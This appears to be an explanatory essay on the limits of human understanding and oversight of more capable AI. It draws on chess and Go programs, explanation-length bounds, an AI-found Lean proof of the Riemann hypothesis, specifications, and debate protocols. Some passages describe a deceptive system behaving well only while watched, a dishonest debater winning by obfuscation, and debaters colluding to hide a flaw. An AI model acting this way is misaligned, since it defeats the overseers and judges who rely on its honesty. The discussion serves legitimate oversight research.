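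A regulator could ask auditors to pass a test like this, much as the lender's officers have to find planted errors. It could also give some teams access to the model's internal workings and others only its outputs, to measure how much that access helps. The results would apply only to the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

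## Whether people can understand systems more capable than themselves

Auditors can plant only the faults they think of, and a system more capable than they are may do things none of them would have thought of. Chess players have faced such machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Even when players cannot foresee a machine's moves, they know a good deal about how it behaves, because predicting its moves is only one part of understanding it.

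### What a spectator may not know

Suppose Jonas, who plays at a local club, is watching the world champion. He may lack four kinds of knowledge about her, and the overseer of an AI system may lack the same four kinds of knowledge about the system.

| What the observer may lack | Jonas at the chess match | The lender's loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next move | Where the champion will move | Whether the model will refuse the next applicant |
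| An explanation after the fact | Why her last move was strong | Why the model refused Ana |
| Knowledge of aims | Whether she is playing to win or would settle for a draw | Whether the model favours reliable borrowers or profitable ones |
| Knowledge of limits | Which positions she handles badly | Which applicants the model handles badly |

Jonas cannot predict all her moves, because if he could, he could play them himself and would be as good as she is. Yet he can be almost certain that she would beat anyone at his club. This argument is associated with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied it to machines. Deep Blue's programmers did not know what moves it would play against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for them. This gave them what *Vingean reflection* calls "a well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to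 win.

By the same argument, an overseer's predictions can be only so accurate. The lender's model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the officer makes 200 on her own. If she predicted each of the model's decisions and adopted her prediction as her own decision, she would make at most 50 mistakes plus one for every wrong prediction. So if 200 mistakes is the best she can do, at least 150 of her predictions must be wrong. She would average at most 17 right out of 20, and would more often than not fail a test that required 18. Training might improve her predictions enough to pass, but only by also making her a better judge of applicants.

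In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader objects that the argument works for Deep Blue only if there is a time limit. With enough time, Jonas could go through its program by hand and work out every move it would make. This is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, Jonas would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work.

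Knowing a system's aims is easier in chess than in most of life, because the rules define winning and Deep Blue's programmers specified what it should look for. Even so, "it is trying to win" can be too vague to predict how a program will play. Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) compares two programs that play Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, maximized its chance of winning, so it played safely once it was ahead. KataGo, a leading open-source program, also takes the expected margin into account and keeps trying to extend its lead. A spectator who knew only that both programs played to win might wrongly expect KataGo to play safely when ahead.

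A beginner can recognize some limits of a more capable system. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. The novice can know this without any skill at chess, just by knowing that the program has no arm. An AI agent with access to email and a bank account can act in far more ways, and it is much harder to list what it cannot do.

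Weaknesses within a system's own field are also hard to find. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, it won four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and its engineers estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). But in the fourth game, Lee's 78th move exposed a weakness in AlphaGo, which made a series of elementary mistakes and lost.

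### How long an exact explanation has to be

Jonas might ask for an account of the champion's play that gives her move in every position. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) derives a lower limit on the length of such an account for an AI system. The derivation treats the system as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs, and defines *K*(*f*) as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f*.

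1. Suppose an explanation of length *L* lets a reader work out the system's output for every possible input.
2. A program could do the same by following the explanation. It would consist of the explanation plus instructions for interpreting it, whose length *c* doesn't depend on the system.
3. This program computes *f*, so *L* + *c* ≥ *K*(*f*).
4. The explanation's length *L* is therefore at least *K*(*f*) − *c*.

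Any shorter explanation must be wrong about at least one input.

For most functions this limit is severe. Suppose a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions and then approves or refuses the applicant. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a complete list of the lender's decisions takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Now count the descriptions that are no more than 500 bits long, or about 60 characters of ordinary text:

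1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1

Even if each of these described a different rule, they would cover fewer than one in 2⁵²³ of the possible rules. Almost no rule has an exact description half as long as the complete list.

Lenders don't choose their rules at random, and the rule that refused Ana fits on two lines. Trained systems have structure too, because a network can do well on new cases only by picking up patterns. Rao shows how much this structure can shorten an explanation if small changes to the input never change the output much. Suppose each case has 1,000 measurements, but they vary together so closely that 10 numbers nearly determine the rest. The length sufficient for an explanation with average error at most δ then grows roughly as (1/δ)¹⁰ instead of (1/δ)¹⁰⁰⁰. When δ is one tenth, this upper bound is still about 10 billion pieces, more than anyone could read, though a particular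 system may need far fewer.

Understanding also doesn't have to be exact. The lower limit implies that a short explanation is wrong somewhere, but it might be wrong only about applicants who will never exist. Rao suggests that explanations much simpler than a complex model must contain substantial errors, which is more than this derivation proves. The advice to regulators is still sound, because a law that requires "full explainability" without stating how much error is allowed may require something impossible.

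Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit that takes account of how good the system is. Leaving out small terms, for any question and its right answer:

length of a complete explanation ≥ *C* − *S*

Here *C* is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. *S* is the system's "surprise" at that answer, which is low if the system gave it a high probability. If *C* is 1,000 bits and *S* is 200, a complete explanation of how the system responds to that question needs at least 800 bits. So a system that does well on complex tasks cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will be incomplete and should ask for the parts that matter.

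They admit that nobody can calculate *C* in practice, so it remains a hypothesis that real tasks are complex enough for the limit to matter. The result is also about long outputs such as texts and images. A yes or no takes only one bit to write down, so the inequality implies almost nothing about Ana's refusal.

Neither limit depends on the system being more capable than people. A list of random answers has no short description, even though it is useless, and a very capable system can have a short description that doesn't help anyone understand it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the program that trained it is far shorter than the list of numbers in the resulting network. That program is a complete recipe for AlphaZero, but someone who had only the program would have to repeat the training to find out what moves AlphaZero plays. Dean notes that one of AlphaGo's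 engineers called that system "really a very, very simple program", and it still surprised everyone. Working out what a description implies can be harder than reading it, and Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their limit ignores the time this takes.

### McGinn and Deutsch on the limits of the mind

Some philosophers think people could never understand certain things, however much time they had. Colin McGinn calls this limit cognitive closure. According to The Conversation, his main example is how the brain produces consciousness, a problem he believes has a natural solution that human brains will never find. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he treats closure as a fact of nature that affects every organism, and denies that the human intellect is "a universal machine". The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond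 a chimpanzee's.

The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he thinks an AI could do so too, which would make it the same kind of thinker as a person. He compares Rees's view to believing that natural events depend on the whims of gods.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* replies that we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because we didn't evolve to understand quantum theory either, and physicists use it every day. Some say that nobody understands quantum theory, but they may mean only that nobody can picture it. On an ability account of understanding, a physicist who can explain an experiment and predict the results of altered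 versions understands a great deal.

Deutsch's position also has a gap. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation that a computer can, but this doesn't show that people can understand everything a computer does. The post on Deutsch's view points out that a child in kindergarten could learn the symbol manipulations of logic and have no idea why she was doing them. A reader of the post adds that if there were something no human could think of, no human could offer it as an example. The lack of known examples is therefore poor evidence against closure.

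If McGinn is right, people may never grasp some of an advanced system's ideas. Learners would stop improving at some point, even with better teaching or more time. His view doesn't identify these ideas in advance, and an AI might also be unable to grasp some ideas. If Deutsch is right, people fail to understand an idea because they lack time, memory, interest or a good teacher, and they could overcome each of these obstacles. An AI might think much faster than a person, but a person could eventually follow any explanation it had.

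These predictions are hard to test against each other, because someone who fails after one year of lessons might succeed after two. The difference may not matter much to an overseer. Even if Deutsch is right, if she needs 40 years to learn an explanation, she will have retired before she can use it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct evidence on whether people can learn from a more capable system comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700.

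The researchers first searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's network for patterns associated with its plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if it could be taught to another AI system that didn't already have it. They then picked positions that illustrated each remaining pattern and used them as puzzles.

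Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages:

1. Solve four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. Look at the same puzzles again, with the moves AlphaZero had calculated.
3. Solve four new puzzles for each concept.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After |
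|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. This breaks the beginner's rule against trading a valuable piece for less valuable ones. The grandmaster, who had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, called the idea "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's moves and then solved two of four new puzzles.

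The grandmasters could therefore understand moves they had failed to predict. AlphaZero supplied only the moves, and the grandmasters worked out the reasons themselves.

The lessons failed to teach another concept, which involved valuing space on the board above material, meaning the number and value of a player's pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. McGinn would expect some failures like this and Deutsch would recommend more lessons, but four examples are far too few to decide between their views.

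The gains are encouraging but uncertain. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves, so there was no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Grandmaster 4 improved by only one puzzle. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing another. The researchers discarded any idea they could not teach to another AI system, so the experiment shows that some of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable but not how many.

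### What Go players learned from AI

Go offers much more data, because professionals have been studying with superhuman programs for years. At first they had only AlphaGo's published games, which showed its moves but not how it had evaluated the alternatives. In October 2017, programmers released Leela Zero, an open-source program that let players try any move and see the likely replies and the change in their chances of winning.

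*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compares the two periods using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For each move, it subtracts the player's chance of winning after the move from the chance after the AI's preferred move. If the AI's move gave a 60 percent chance and the player's gave 56.5, the gap was 3.5 points, about the average. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it fell clearly once players had the open-source programs. Players who were doing military service and couldn't use these programs did not improve.

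Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. In Woodward's terms, players could use the new programs to answer what-if questions. But the programs also allowed unlimited practice, whereas players had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games to study, so having more examples may explain some of the improvement.

Memorization cannot explain all of the improvement in professional Go players' decisions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose. About 60 percent of the moves differed from the AI's choice, and these improved too. Players also made better moves just after an opponent departed from the AI's recommended sequence,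 when a memorized sequence would no longer have helped.

But the improvement may be confined to the opening. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also found the largest gains early in the game. Shin, Kim and Kim found no clear improvement between moves 51 and 140, and the later study looked only at the first 60 moves. A competitive Go player objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these moves rarely decide a game and that players memorize many of them.

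Professional play has also changed beyond the opening, according to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026). The study measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since 2016, players have kept more of these connected conflicts open at once, as the strongest programs do. The rise began around 2008, though, so AlphaGo can't be its only cause. Players also still make more errors as the conflicts accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that AI disrupted the choice of openings only modestly and briefly by the standards of four centuries of recorded games.

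Players may learn from AI to find some good moves without being able to say why they are good. In an MIT Technology Review article that towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum, Kim, a top Go player, says that learning from AI is mostly a matter of "developing a gut feeling". According to the article, even the best players don't understand all of the AI's moves. The grandmasters, by contrast, could follow AlphaZero's idea before they could find such moves themselves.

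The gap remains large even for the best student. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day. According to Yangcheng Evening News, 37.5 percent of his moves match the AI's suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He had not expected KataGo's third move in the first game, and he said it made his preparation worthless. He lost that game but won the next two (Kwon 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*). The head start makes the result hard to compare with Lee Sedol's.

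Comparable experiments outside games are hard to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that people may learn faster now that models can explain their actions in English. This is plausible, and an explanation can be useful for teaching even if it doesn't describe what produced the output, as long as its reasons are good. But a Go player can check any idea against the program's estimate of who is winning, while doctors and engineers seldom have a test that is as quick and reliable.

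### What a capability gap threatens first

As AI systems become more capable than people, people lose the ability to predict the systems' decisions before they lose the ability to explain them afterwards. An overseer can't predict all the decisions of a system that is better than she is at a task, and the further ahead it is, the more of them she must get wrong. She may still be able to understand those decisions afterwards, since the grandmasters could appreciate ideas they had missed. But explanations become harder to obtain as the system's reasons take longer to follow, and some Go moves already puzzle the best players.

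Whether people know a system's aims depends less on how far its capabilities exceed theirs than on how they made it. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had specified it, whereas a lender might not know what its model has learned to favour, even if the model is worse than its staff. A capability gap adds the danger Amodei described, that a deceptive system would behave well while people watched. Whether people know a system's limits depends partly on what it can access, which they can restrict without being cleverer than it is. A gap mainly makes it harder to foresee what the system might do with that access.

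Everyone knew that Deep Blue was built to win at chess and could only move pieces, so not knowing its next move did little harm. If the spectators had not known its goal, they could not even have predicted who would win.

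## Checking results that nobody understands

The spectators at Deep Blue's match could at least tell who had won, because anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate. Similarly, when an AI system finds a proof and a computer checks it, mathematicians can now be sure the proof is right even if they cannot follow it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum

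ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that the extended function equals zero only where *s* is a negative even number or has a real part of ½. If true, it would limit how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalization to related functions, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and there was no readable paper. Alpöge said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. He later admitted that this was a joke and that it was really about 60,000 (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand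 the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He had guided the work, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

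| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
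| Could the proof be exploiting a fault in the checker? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled. A separate checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on.

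### What people still had to understand

A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to know that it is the right statement. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that *n* must also be less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, so the theorem would apply to nothing, but Lean would still accept a proof of it. *Prove2Me* (2026) warns that statements written by AI can be empty in this way, or lack a condition, and still count as "proved".

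Other mismatches are easier to spot if someone checks for them. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check because it is only a few lines long and rests on definitions that Mathlib's experts had already examined. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake like the one about Fermat, since most botched statements are false and so can't be proved,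 but it wouldn't rule out an empty statement.

People also need reasons to trust the checkers. In July 2026 a Lean proof appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step. Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a second, independent checker also accepted the false proof.

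Lean's developers responded with better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The developers then used AI to translate it into another programming language, because a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to occur in the other's. The consistency proof still relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that a version of set theory is consistent. Durán and Formanek's reliabilism faces a similar regress, in which each reason depends on a further one, but Lean's assumptions are few and specialists can examine each of them.

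### The Clay Institute's requirement

The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 4 December the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the proof but predicted that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

The word "understanding" doesn't appear in the rules of the prize, which date from 2018. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets these conditions:

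- A refereed publication of worldwide repute has published the solution. The institute may relax this if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- The solution has gained general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, which the institute may judge by publications, conferences and awards.
- The institute is satisfied that the solution answers the official problem. It decides after a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, has examined the solution.

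Mathematicians could accept the theorem because Lean has checked the proof, publish papers about the theorem's consequences and still not know why it is true. The rules, read literally, would then allow the institute to award the prize. But according to the December statement, the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute alone decides what its rules mean, so it can insist on understanding without rewriting them.

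This requirement doesn't specify who has to understand the proof or how well. A test could make it more precise. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros that break the pattern. Any correct proof must therefore use some property of the zeta function that theirs lacks. A mathematician who understands Alpöge's proof should be able to say where the argument fails for their function. This is a what-if question like those about Ana's loan, and having Lean's certificate isn't enough to answer it.

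Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to understand a system so that they can prevent harm. But the Clay Institute set its problems partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, so it would still have a reason to require that understanding even if checking improved.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs should be intelligible and shareable. A traditional proof gives each reader her own reasons to believe the theorem. If she doubts it, she can in principle go through the steps without trusting anyone. A reader who spent five seconds on each of the AI proof's 17 million lines, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 12 years, so in practice she has to trust the computer.

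The opposing view has a long history. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. This definition doesn't mention readers. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call the modern version the Standard View and quote one of its defenders, Jeremy Avigad, who holds that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim". Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, holds that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. According to an essay in Boston Review, the referees of his own 1998 proof about stacking spheres "became exhausted and quit". He then led an eleven-year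 project to have a computer check the proof.

De Toffoli and Duede's argument would be a weak reason to doubt the theorem. They accept that mathematicians already rely on one another for work outside their own areas, and a tired referee is more likely to miss a gap than six separate checkers are. The argument works better as an account of what the Lean file lacks. Weatherall and Wolfson describe Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while they search for proofs. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A defender of the Standard View can agree with Buzzard and still call the Lean file a proof.

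### Shorter and more readable versions

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that had about 76,000 lines and passed all of Rubinstein's checks. At five seconds a line, someone could read it in 13 working days. The same team's "readable" edition has about 300,000 lines, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow.

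Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of traditional number theory, with help from several AI models. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not itself fully prove any of them. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

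AI may do much of the explaining. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that explaining will be harder than turning ordinary proofs into formal ones, because an explanation has to suit its audience. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao expects AI tools to become considerably better at exposition, but warns that too much polish can leave a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". Its readers could easily overrate their understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did with zips and locks.

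### Science when AI is better at it

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, extend the case for understanding to all of science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people should use the answers but would lose something that science exists to provide, "durable, collective human understanding". Such understanding is spread across many people, who pass it on to new researchers.

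They deliberately assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human scientists, so their argument doesn't depend on its current mistakes. They value understanding for its own sake, but also because a society that doesn't understand what it relies on can't notice when something goes wrong, or contest it. From this they derive a test with two parts:

- *Human understanding*: researchers should hand a task over to AI only if scientists as a group can still make sense of the results for themselves, argue for or against them, and keep the skills this takes.
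- *Human direction*: accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

A result that has passed accepted checks but that nobody can explain would carry the label "verified" but not "understood". The Riemann hypothesis belongs in this category for now. Papers that rely on such a result would have to say so, including the many whose theorems assume the hypothesis.

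The test and the label partly conflict. Read strictly, the test would have barred Alpöge from delegating so much of the argument to Claude, since nobody could explain the result when it appeared. The label allows such results into the scientific record and marks understanding them as work still to do. The label seems more practical, because a ban would have delayed the proof, while the label only requires honesty about it.

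One objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner, people would die because we insisted on understanding. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors may use a treatment that has worked in trials while researchers look for the explanation, as they have with lithium. In an exceptional emergency, a democratic decision could even suspend the first part of the test for the research itself. They concede that money spent explaining things that already work can't be spent finding new ones. They would first fund explanations of findings whose failure would do serious harm or that many other findings depend on.

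Another objection is that scientists have always depended on experts. Heidari and Mohseni answer that people can question a human expert and hold her to account, and that her understanding is part of the community's. If only an AI understands a result, the community's understanding has a gap. But an AI can answer questions too, so their answer depends mostly on the claim that the understanding must be human, which a critic may reject. Their less contestable reason is that until people can confirm an AI's reliability and aims without relying on AI, some of them must be able to check its work. This reason is weakest in mathematics, where Lean does much of the checking, and stronger in fields that have nothing like Lean.

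### What a specification can cover

Software is the field most like mathematics in this respect. In theory, once the statement about a program is right, Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes of its proof that "only its existence matters". For a program that compresses files, the statement might be:

for every file *x*, decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

This is a specification, which states what the program is supposed to achieve. A proof would cover every possible file, which testing could not do. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The team behind seL4, a highly secure piece of operating-system software, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. AI can now do much of this work.

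The lender's scoring rule can have specifications too. "Age makes no difference to the score" is false, since Ana scores 2 at 23 and would score 5 at 25. "Age makes no difference to applicants with no missed payments" is true, because both lines of the formula then give 2*I*. But nobody can prove or refute "the rule treats young applicants fairly" until someone decides what fairness means. The rule is fair if fairness means the second specification, but not if it means the first.

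"The agent acts safely" is even harder to specify formally. A formal statement can describe files and scores completely because they are data, but harm happens to people, so a proof that an agent will never harm anyone would need a mathematical model of everyone it might affect. The proof would be only as good as that model. Narrower rules leave gaps. For example, an agent that provably never deletes a file without permission might still overwrite it with zeros. Adding prohibitions doesn't solve this, because an agent could satisfy them all by doing nothing, which can also be harmful if the agent is supposed to monitor a patient.

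People also disagree about what counts as harm, and they change their minds. Heidari and Mohseni deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. They argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote. Similarly, an AI could draft a specification of safety, but people would have to debate it and revise it later.

Proofs can still secure parts of a system. For example, a proof can show that the software around an agent blocks every payment above €100. But progress may be slower on parts that have no specification. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, AI could improve quickly at many things while people remain unable to test whether it is safe.

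### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check answers that have no formal specification. Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either, and training rewards whichever the judge believes. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie. Suppose one system assures a judge that the lender's opaque model ignores age. To refute this, the other need only produce two applicants who differ in age alone and get different decisions. The judge can check this pair in a minute, though she might never have found it herself among thousands of files.

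In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) later had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without debate. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The debaters in these studies were much weaker than current models, so the percentages are poor evidence of how well a judge would do today.

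A dishonest debater can also win by being obscure. Suppose it presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and its opponent can't find the faulty one. A judge who checks a single step at random will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes a remedy in which one system breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how probable each of them is. An opponent that gives every step a 99.9 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, gives the whole argument only about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if it doesn't know where the error is. The paper proves that an honest system can win without far more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these estimates.

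In a debate about safety, the judge applies her own idea of harm to whatever the debaters show her, so nobody has to write a specification first. But she has to recognize harm when she sees it, and the debaters have to be real opponents. If both would benefit from hiding the same flaw, they might both stay silent about it.
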